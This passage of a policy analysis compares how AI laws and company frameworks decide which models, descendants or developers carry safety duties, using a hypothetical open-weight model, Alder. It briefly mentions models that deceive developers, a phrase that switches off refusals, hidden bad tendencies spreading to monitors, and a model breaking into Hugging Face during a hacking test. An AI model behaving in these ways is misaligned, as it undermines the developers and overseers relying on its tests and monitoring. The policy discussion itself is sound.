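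The officials also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as a covered model. A developer can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together. The order states that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Another section directs officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Designation is therefore partly a way to give defenders early access.

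The White House finished the framework on 1 August, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Two days later an official confirmed that it was final but would not describe its contents, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House previewed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right sent the White House a letter asking it to publish the framework. It was still secret when Stan wrote about the letter on 9 September.

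The order contains no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. It is harder to judge how free developers are to refuse in practice, because outsiders cannot see what they gain by joining or lose by declining. A company that sells to the government, or wants a say in who gets early access, might find it hard to refuse. OpenAI's announcements of 1 and 3 September describe Astra's hacking ability in some detail but don't mention a federal review, so they don't show whether one took place.

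### Designation by the European Commission

The EU's AI Act attaches binding duties to a model's capabilities. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have such capabilities, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

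Annex XIII lists technical factors for the Commission to consider, including the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools. It also lists deployment factors, such as how many people and businesses use the model. The Act presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

The companies' thresholds mostly concern particular dangers, but the EU's concerns general ability and rises as the best models improve. A specialised virology model could be very dangerous and still fall below the EU's threshold because it does little else well. The Commission may never have used its power to designate a model below the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It may have had little need to, since leading models tend to exceed that threshold. The power would be most useful for a small model that acquired dangerous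 abilities with little compute, but the Commission would first have to find out that the model existed.

### Reasons not to look

If duties begin when a developer discovers a dangerous capability, the developer has a reason to avoid discovering one, by running fewer tests or stopping as soon as the results look reassuring. Testing can also be weak without bad faith. In an October 2024 entry in its policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

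Developers have a commercial reason to test for some abilities. Security companies will pay for a model that finds software flaws, and OpenAI published Astra's scores. But hardly any customer will pay for evidence that a model can help make a weapon, so developers have little commercial reason to test for that.

The best remedy is probably to reverse the burden of proof, so that duties apply unless the developer shows that its model is safely below the threshold. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it tightened its controls more than three weeks before concluding that Astra was Critical. Anthropic went further with its threshold for AI research capability. By February 2026 it was finding it harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed that threshold. It had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than its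 Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

Reversing the burden of proof makes ignorance much less useful to developers, but it would be absurd to demand such proof from everyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face. The law would first need a simpler filter, such as training compute or a specific reason for suspicion. Outside testers could then help check whether the remaining developers had looked hard enough for dangerous capabilities, if they had access like that described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In these assessments, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, four outside organisations evaluate the alignment of its models and the company's safeguards and monitoring.

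A law that requires these tests must also require developers to contain them, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, therefore calls for using sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research.

### Criteria that nobody can contest

A developer can hardly argue that the NSA has misjudged its model without knowing what the NSA measured. The American order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it creates no right enforceable against the government. According to Stan, the organisations that wrote to the White House argued that secrecy helps the biggest laboratories and leaves everyone else uninformed. A small company fine-tuning an open-weight model could not tell whether it was approaching the threshold.

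Some secrecy is reasonable. Published hacking problems could give attackers ideas and can end up in training data. OpenAI needed a fresh test for Astra because of the training data problem. But a regulator can hide the test questions and still publish the threshold, the kinds of evidence it accepts and a way to appeal. The EU's criteria are public, and a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. Secrecy also does less damage while the review is voluntary, and it would be much harder to defend if Congress made the same classified test a condition for releasing a model.

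The companies publish their thresholds but also decide whether their own models have crossed them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of that framework, supports the new lower thresholds and stronger security but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

Competition gives companies another reason to be lenient with themselves. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Its 2026 policy separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because if a careful company paused, the least careful ones might set the pace. OpenAI may relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. Google DeepMind also considers competitors' models when deciding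 how much risk is acceptable.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to solve this problem by agreement. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each shared threshold, but OpenAI has not said exactly where the first one should be. A binding law would give companies less reason to match their weakest competitor, at least in the countries where it applied.

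### Testing Alder

Suppose a law adopted thresholds like OpenAI's and applied them to anyone who makes or changes a model or system. Alder's developer would have to test it before release. Because anyone will be able to retrain Alder, the developer would have to test a version without refusals, preferably after fine-tuning it on data an attacker might use. If Alder crossed the biological threshold, releasing the weights would be hard to justify, although Google DeepMind's framework would allow it if the company judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Assume instead that Alder is below every threshold.

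Under this kind of capability trigger, the company in case 1 has no duties, because ranking CVs does not make Alder any better at hacking or making weapons. This spares the company needless work, but it does not protect an older applicant whom the tool ranks unfairly. Protecting that applicant would require separate rules on hiring.

In case 2, a capability trigger can cover what the EU's high-risk rules miss. If the virology data takes Alder over the biological threshold, duties apply even though the company only wants to do research. A potato laboratory whose model has learned nothing useful about human viruses would only have to test it. Losing the refusals would not trigger duties by itself, because Alder's developer had already tested the model without them and found it below the threshold.

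Getting the virology company to run the test is difficult. By default, OpenAI adds safety measures to its own fine-tuned models only if it has reason to believe that their capabilities have increased significantly. Training on virology data ought to count as a reason. But people who study potato viruses may not think of their model as a possible weapon or know how to test whether it could be used as one.

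In case 3, a regulator would test the smaller model directly and would not need to prove that it came from Alder. The model would be covered only if it had picked up dangerous abilities from Alder's answers. But training it took only 10^24 FLOP, so a regulator that used compute to choose which models to examine would probably overlook it. The Commission could designate it only if its capabilities or impact were comparable to those of the most advanced models.

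The result in case 4 depends on whether the law requires tests of models or of systems. Alder's weights haven't changed, so a law that covered only models might require nothing new. OpenAI's framework also covers powerful agents and significant changes in how a model is deployed, and a rule like that would require the company to test its agent for hacking ability. Alder's developer could have anticipated part of the problem by testing Alder with the tools and inference compute that later systems were likely to have, as Google DeepMind tries to do. But tools keep improving, so Alder could cross the hacking threshold a year after release without anyone changing its weights.

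## The case for attaching duties to model lineages

The virology company in case 2 may not realise that it should test its model, but it does know which model it started from. Under a lineage trigger, some of the safety duties attached to Alder would carry over to every model made from it. The evidence about Alder's safety would also carry over, until somebody showed that a particular descendant had changed enough to need a separate assessment.

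### Why duties might follow the weights

Because fine-tuning usually adds so little compute, a fine-tuned model probably gets most of its abilities and flaws from the original training. If Alder tends to deceive people, or if a certain phrase switches off its refusals, a version that a company retrains on customer-service transcripts will probably have the same flaw. Google DeepMind already reasons this way when it decides whether two versions of its own models count as the same model.

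Testing every descendant from scratch would also take far too long. Companies can follow the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for these models. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and methods. Nobody could do that for each of the hundreds of thousands of models on Hugging Face. If many of them are close relatives of a few originals, it makes more sense to test the originals thoroughly and then check what changed in each descendant.

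A lineage trigger also applies early, because a company knows which model it has downloaded before it starts fine-tuning. If duties pass down by default, a company can't avoid them by renaming a copy or retraining it slightly. A record of descent would still be useful years later, because a regulator that learned of a flaw in Alder could warn everyone who had built on it. This assumes the regulator can find out what a model descends from, which is easier when its developer is honest about it.

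The argument is much weaker for abilities that a modification adds. Earlier tests of Alder cannot show what it later learned from virology data, and a small amount of training can sometimes change a model a great deal. Descent is therefore a good reason to presume that a model has its parent's dangers, but not that those are its only dangers.

### What counts as a descendant

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) defined "covered model derivatives" to include unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and copies changed after training by means other than fine-tuning. A company therefore could not avoid the label by adding a browser to a copy. Fine-tuned copies also counted, within limits. A model trained only on another model's outputs fell outside the definition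 because it is not a copy.

The bill classed a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $50,000, although an untouched copy was a derivative. It is hard to see why legislators would have wanted this, and it may have been a drafting mistake. Other parts of the bill made the gap less serious. Before training began, a developer had to explain how it would test for risks from later modifications, which here included fine-tuning of any size and the removal of safeguards.

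The RAISE Act, as New York's legislators first passed it (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), covered two kinds of frontier model. One was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The other was a model distilled from one of those, if its own compute cost more than $5 million. Covering distilled models was sensible, since distillation can pass on dangerous abilities without copying any weights.

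The clause was narrow. It covered models distilled from the first kind of frontier model, but not models distilled from those distilled models. The smaller model also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, so a model that had learned only Alder's virology might not qualify, even if virology was the dangerous part. The cost included only the final training run, which seems to leave out the cost of generating the larger model's answers.

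The clause never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with amendments already agreed (Gluck, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, 2026), and signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendments removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test, and copied California's newer definition almost word for word (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

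That definition partly reflects the lineage idea. In the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", who must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. On the most natural reading, a small company's fine-tuned version of a frontier model could also be a frontier model, even though the company would have no duties. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), has nearly the same wording.

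### When a descendant becomes a new model

If duties pass from a model to its descendants, there has to be a point at which a descendant counts as a new model and someone else takes on the duties. SB 1047 set a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP and $10 million of fine-tuning, although a state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use a relative compute threshold to help judge whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, the answer depends on the individual case, but the Commission will generally presume a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

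The Commission has a reasonable argument for a relative threshold. Training a large model on a given set of documents takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the size of the model. But a relative threshold still measures how much compute the modifier used, which is a poor guide to what the model learned.

The Californian and European thresholds are close together for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third of which is about 3.3×10^25. The gap widens as models grow. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the Commission's threshold is eleven times California's, so a modifier could use far more compute before taking on any duties under the European rule.

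Many modifiers will not know how much compute the original training used, and developers often keep the figure private. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines provide two substitute thresholds for modifiers who cannot reasonably find out or estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22) for other general-purpose models.

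These substitutes can be much stricter than the main rule. Alder was trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, so a company that knows this can use up to 10^25 FLOP to modify it before becoming a provider, but one that does not know can use only a third as much. If the original model took 5×10^24 FLOP, the limit is fifty times lower for a company that does not know the figure. Some caution is reasonable when the facts are missing, but here the modifier faces a stricter limit because the original developer did not disclose its compute.

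Hardly anyone will reach either threshold soon. The European Commission says that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. Its guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

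The one-third rule does not apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, explains that anything the original provider does to a model after its main training run, including fine-tuning, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Alder's developer therefore cannot escape its duties by calling a heavily retrained Alder a new model, and must keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, it may be unclear which of them modified the model. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor.

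Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. Because the Act counts a later version as the same model, a provider could try to argue that a much improved version keeps the old one's deadline.

### Who inherits the duties

Under SB 1047, the developer of a covered model remained responsible for its derivatives. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent them from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and could not pass its liability to customers by contract. Someone who modified the model became a developer only if they crossed the threshold for a new covered model.

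There is good reason to place these duties on the original developer, which knows the most about the model and decides whether to release its weights. But after an open release, the developer has little control over how the model is used or modified. The bill partly recognised this by requiring a developer to be able to shut down only the derivatives it controlled. For other derivatives, the developer had to meet its duty of care largely before release, by testing what people could do with the model. A developer that could not rule out dangerous modifications would have been safest keeping the weights private, and supporters of open models could fairly object to that.

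The Commission instead places duties on the modifier once the modification is large enough, although the original provider may still have duties of its own. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier's duties cover only the change. The modifier must document what it did, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. It does not have to reconstruct the original model's history.

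The guidelines are much more demanding when the original model carries systemic risk. The Commission presumes that a heavily modified version carries it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the extra safety duties. The Commission argues that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

The modifier can try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that its model is much less capable than the most advanced ones. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards are not enough to rebut the presumption, because somebody still needs to manage the risks of a dangerous model that has good safeguards. Of the existing rules, this one is closest to what supporters of a lineage trigger want, but it applies only after an enormous amount of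 retraining.

Compute may not remain the only consideration. The Commission's AI Office has since published another set of answers, and CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that responsibility may shift depending on both how much a model is modified and who has operational control. That would help when a company changes a model very little but has sole control over how it runs.

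### Inheriting approval

So far the descendant has inherited duties, so someone must test it, document it or answer for it because its parent was covered. A descendant can also inherit approval, so that its maker may rely on the parent's assessment and do less. A law can contain both, as SB 1047 did. It required a developer to file a compliance statement within 30 days of first using or releasing a covered model, but did not require a new one for a derivative if the developer had already filed one for the parent.

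The EU's Code of Practice has a more careful version. A company picks a "safe reference model", normally one that has passed a full risk assessment. The company must also know enough about that model's design, abilities and safeguards. It can then treat another model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if three conditions hold. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The other model must score no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. And there must be no known difference between the two, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

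A model that passes for a given systemic risk can skip independent external evaluation for that risk. If it passes for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for its most capable models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, demonstrates that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

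This rule seems to have begun with descent, but it does not require it. An older version of METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template for companies, has a section on "safely derived models". The version that METR updated for the final Code, METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), has one on "similarly safe or safer models" instead. The change is an improvement because approval should depend on whether the two models are similar in the ways that affect the risk, and a descendant may differ from its parent in those ways.

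Lawmakers who apply a parent model's duties to its modified versions assume that the parent's dangers survive modification. This assumption is more reliable than the one behind inherited approval, that the parent's safety survives, because a little fine-tuning usually leaves a model's knowledge intact but may remove its refusals. Lawmakers should therefore be more willing to pass down duties than approval.

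A model can also be approved on the basis of one that never had the full assessment. Under the Code, a model can serve as a safe reference if it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, and the company knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses that status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped on the second model. A serious flaw in the reference could continue to affect the second model throughout that time, although the Code separately requires companies to reassess a model when new evidence undermines their case for it.

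Inherited duties have other problems. They can burden a harmless descendant, such as a potato laboratory's model, because of dangers its parent had. They can also lead some companies to build on an obscure model instead of a well-tested, regulated one, if only the regulated one brings duties. Merging raises a further problem because the new model has two or more parents. Averaging Alder's weights with another model's takes almost no compute, so it could meet the Commission's one-third test only if the other model's training counts towards the modification.

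### Could small developers carry the burden?

One objection is that a startup could inherit duties written for a company a thousand times its size. *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), by the law firm Burgher Gray, raises this objection to New York's distillation clause. It describes a hypothetical startup with $30 million in capital that has spent $5 million on distillation and would have to write safety protocols for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people.

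The bill's text does not support this. Its duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Burgher Gray's startup would have needed about twenty such projects to qualify. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) explains, the distillation clause brought in smaller models, while the spending test limited the number of developers covered. The clause would mostly have stopped large companies from excluding their own distilled models from their safety protocols.

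The objection still holds against lineage rules in general, and the laws above address it in different ways. New York exempted small spenders, California left responsibility for derivatives with the original developer, and the Commission limits most modifiers' duties to what they changed. But a spending test exempts cheap modifications regardless of their danger. The original developer cannot inspect a model that somebody has altered on their own computers. And a modifier that only documents its changes may never find out how they interact with the original model.

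Inherited approval could help small developers more than any of these exemptions, because a company that could rely on Alder's test results would only have to examine how its own model differs from Alder. The Code makes this hard for outsiders. A developer can use another company's model as a reference only if it has the weights and all the information needed for a full risk assessment of that model, but somebody who downloads Alder gets little more than the weights.

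The AI Act requires providers, including those of open-weight models with systemic risk, to give documentation to companies that build systems on their models. But this documentation covers matters such as intended tasks, technical requirements and the origin of the training data, which is much less than a full risk assessment. A small developer could therefore inherit Alder's duties without being able to inherit its approval. A fairer lineage rule would require the original developer to share its test results and methods with people who build on its model, except for details that would help an attacker.

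### Four rules applied to four companies

Alder was trained with too little compute for either of the American rules, which start at 10^26 operations. The table therefore describes a hypothetical larger Alder, trained with 2×10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, whose developer follows the EU's Code. The four companies do the same things as before.

| Case | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as first passed | EU one-third rule | EU Code of Practice |
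|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hiring tool | A derivative; Alder's developer owes care against critical harm | Alder's developer keeps its duties; the hiring company has none | No new provider | Alder's developer reassesses only if such uses materially affect systemic risk |
| 2. Virology fine-tune | Too cheap to count as a fine-tuned derivative | No duties for the virology company | No new provider | Alder's developer should have tested its safeguards against fine-tuning |
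| 3. Distilled model | Not a copy, so not a derivative | Probably too cheap; its maker is too small in any case | A separate model with ordinary duties | Does not apply below the systemic-risk level |
| 4. Agent with tools | A derivative; Alder's developer owes care against critical harm | Alder's developer must plan tests for added software and computing power | No new provider | New tools and more inference compute can require a fresh assessment |

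None of the four rules imposes a duty on the virology company, although case 2 ought to suit a lineage trigger. Legislators and the Commission wanted to exempt ordinary fine-tuning, so they set thresholds based on compute or cost. Even for the original, smaller Alder, the Commission's threshold is more than 3,000 times the compute the company used.

A lighter duty with a much lower threshold would do better here. It could require anyone who fine-tuned a covered model and released or sold the result to register it, name its parent and describe the new training data. An entry that mentioned virology could then prompt a test of whether the model helps with biological weapons. The potato laboratory would fill in a form and perhaps run one test. This duty would reach a company that had not thought about the danger, though it would not stop anyone determined to hide what they were doing.

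In case 3, the outcome depends heavily on who distills the model. If an outside company does it, the result counts as a new model under the EU's rules. At 10^24 FLOP, it is probably a general-purpose model, which brings ordinary duties such as documentation, but it is far below the systemic-risk threshold. If Alder's own developer had made the same small model, the Commission would probably treat it as part of Alder, with all of Alder's safety duties.

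The cost of training with 10^24 FLOP could have come close to New York's $5 million line. Such training takes about 880,000 hours on an A100 chip at full speed, which would cost about $1.8 million at an assumed $2 an hour, or $4.4 million if the chips run at 40 per cent of full speed. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of training a distilled model of the same ability would fall further below the line each year.

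Cases 1 and 4 leave the weights unchanged, so the one-third rule doesn't apply. SB 1047 covers both through its clause on copies combined with other software. That adds little in case 1, because unfairly rejecting older applicants is not a critical harm. It matters more in case 4, where the added tools could make Alder good at hacking. The Code also helps in case 4. Under it, additional tools and inference compute can require a new assessment, and companies should test a model with the kind of software they expect people to use with it. But both rules leave this work to Alder's developer. None of the four rules requires the company that built the agent to test it, even though that company can see what the agent does every day.

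## The case for regulating the developer instead

The company that builds the agent in case 4 may have ten employees, none of whom knows how to test for hacking ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan would start instead with the five to ten American companies that they think develop AI at the frontier. They argue that a frontier AI law should impose duties on a company once its research effort reaches a certain size, and that those duties should cover everything risky the company does.

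Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research has to aim at models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a bank that spent as much on fraud detection would presumably not be covered. The figure is an illustration, and legislators could pick another sum, count only spending on compute, or require a company to meet two tests.

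### Why a company might be easier to define than a model

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can foresee the uses of frontier AI, and they think training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. They object to a capability trigger because much of the point of regulating frontier AI now is to find out which abilities and tendencies are dangerous and how to measure them. Researchers still disagree, for example, about whether experiments in which models deceive their developers predict how models will behave in ordinary use. If duties began only after someone had shown that a model was dangerous, they would come too late to help produce that evidence.

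They don't discuss lineage as a separate trigger, but they do discuss one of its main problems, which is deciding when a changed model becomes a new one. Their proposal would avoid that decision by requiring a large developer to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it trains, stores or runs. Between reports, the developer would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or to add substantially to the risk of severe harm, whether it described the decision as a new release, an update or a new training method.

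Some of the difficulty comes back, because someone has to judge which decisions are major, and the developer will usually judge first. But the developer could no longer avoid a duty by arguing that a heavily retrained model is legally the old one. Legislators could also keep the law up to date more easily, because frontier companies change more slowly than their models, and a legislator with no technical training can follow what a company spends.

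### Dangers that no single model contains

Some of the dangers Ball and Ramakrishnan describe do not come from a model. A foreign government might steal a poorly guarded algorithm and use it to train powerful models of its own. A developer might fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages the systems that keep its work safe. Or its executives might quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such incidents. A law that regulated only how the developer handled its models would not cover these dangers.

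Other dangers come from combining models. Suppose a developer has removed knowledge of how to make biological weapons from a highly capable agent, but also has a much weaker model that still has some of that knowledge. Each might look acceptable when tested separately, but together they could be dangerous. So could a hundred small models working in parallel, even though each may have taken little compute to train. Flaws can also spread between models. If a developer uses a model with hidden bad tendencies to train its successors or to monitor the company's security, the damage may reach systems that have passed their own tests.

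These examples are good evidence for duties that cover the whole company, but weaker evidence for a spending trigger, because the trigger and the duty are separate choices. A law triggered by a single model above 10^26 operations could also cover the whole company, and Ball and Ramakrishnan call that design a sensible intermediate step. Only the example of the hundred small models clearly supports a different trigger, because the law would not apply to the company if none of its models crossed the compute threshold.

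### Banks and medicines

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American regulators approve medicines one at a time, which makes sense because a medicine seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight if its procedures fail, so many rules apply to the bank itself and vary with features such as its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system needs similar attention, because people keep finding new ways to attack it and the developer must keep watching for them.

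The comparison suits a model that its developer runs on its own computers, but it suits Alder less well, because better procedures at the developer can't improve copies of the weights that strangers have already downloaded. Alder is more like a medicine that customers can take home and reformulate. Regulating the manufacturer can still affect how the medicine is tested before sale and whether it is sold, but has little effect on what customers do with it afterward.

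### How California and New York combine compute with revenue

Legislators have so far combined a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

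SB 53's modification clause, which New York later copied, counts both the compute used in a model's original training run and the compute a developer later uses to modify it. This might seem to bring in downstream companies. Suppose a small company downloads a model that someone else trained with 2×10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 3×10^21. The clause does not specify who must have done the original run, so the fine-tuned version is probably still a frontier model.

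As in New York, that does not make the small company a frontier developer. The definition requires a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and this company used about 1/30,000 of that amount. A prosecutor could argue that the definition refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the rule for adding up compute, and that the original run therefore counts against the small company. But that reading would make the words about what the person used almost redundant, because anyone who trained a frontier model would automatically qualify, and courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute redundant. SB 53 therefore probably does not cover a company that modifies another developer's model unless its own modifications take more than 10^26 operations.

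The clause mainly stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by counting each stage of its own training separately. If a company spends 9×10^25 operations on initial training and another 2×10^25 on reinforcement learning, it must count them together.

If two companies split the training, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. For example, one company might train a model with 8×10^25 operations and a second might add 3×10^25. The total of 1.1×10^26 makes it a frontier model, but neither company used more than 10^26, so neither is a frontier developer and nobody owes the duties. The same could happen within a single corporate group, because SB 53 adds affiliates together when it measures revenue but not when it measures compute. A court might disregard a deliberate split, but it would have to go beyond the statute's wording.

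### Three bills before Congress

The *FRONTIER Act*, as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House in July 2026, goes further towards regulating by size. It starts with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds tests of revenue and spending, both of which a developer must meet. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

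The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework covering each of their frontier models, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. A government-licensed verification organisation would assess very large developers' governance and risk monitoring as well as their framework. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's co-sponsor Scott Franklin defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

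The July text defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specifications. It leaves out California's words about how much compute "the person has used". The omission makes it somewhat easier to argue that a company fine-tuning someone else's frontier model is a frontier developer, but the company would still need to meet both financial tests before any framework or audit requirement applied to it.

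The bill partly accounts for repurposing by the original developer. A substantial modification includes releasing a model's weights, offering a new way to fine-tune it or adding a feature, if the change is significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a change is a substantial modification. The company's size determines whether the duties apply, and changes in deployment help determine when it must do more.

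By December, Representative Lori Trahan had produced a revised FRONTIER Act and two rival proposals had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December to oversee what his press release (via Targeted News Service) calls the most advanced AI development. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, similar to how regulators treat medicines.

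The SAFE AI Act looks more like bank supervision. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The bill would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into developing them. A limit on growth could hardly attach to one model, because growth is measured by comparing models. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt development.

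The SAFE AI Act's coverage is less settled than its powers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors aim it at "frontier labs" and "frontier models" without giving a threshold for either, and Representative Don Beyer says they are still seeking advice on the text. The term they choose will matter a good deal for repurposing, because a rule about frontier labs could leave out a small company that releases a modified frontier model, which a rule about frontier models could include.

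### Six companies by name

The White House has avoided thresholds by dealing with particular companies. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the administration's AI task force agreed dates with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company promised that by 31 December it would hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Each also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

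A list of names is very hard to game through accounting. None of the six companies on it can escape by training a slightly smaller model or moving its research budget to a subsidiary. But the promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline. The list also leaves out companies that haven't signed, including Amazon and Microsoft, and a new laboratory would join only if it chose to. A list is a reasonable way to decide quickly whom to ask for help, but a statute would need a general test so that it also applied to companies that would rather stay off the list.

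### When a small firm changes a powerful model

Regulating large developers is least effective when a small organization does the dangerous work. A company with a dozen employees, which will never spend close to $1 billion, can download a powerful open-weight model, train it on virology data or remove its refusals, and offer the result to the public.

Ball's own draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, shows how an entity rule treats such a company. Anyone who fine-tunes a model is the "developer" of the fine-tuned version, but only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on frontier research over 36 months must publish a safety framework. As an exception, developers of language models designed primarily for children would have to publish a document on how the model should behave, whatever the company's size. A tiny company would therefore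 have to publish this document if it turned Alder into a children's reading tutor, but not if it turned Alder into a virology expert.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They reply that a law on large developers would still be necessary, because the most advanced models would pose dangers of their own and somebody would have to investigate them. That is a convincing defence of having such a law, but it does not help with the small company. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the dangers that remain.

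Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that if only a manageable number of smaller firms worked on, say, models that could help with biological weapons, a second law could set a different entity test for them. If there were too many such firms, governments might restrict who can possess or use powerful models, but the two fear for personal liberty and doubt that the restrictions would work without intensive international coordination. They have more confidence in spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

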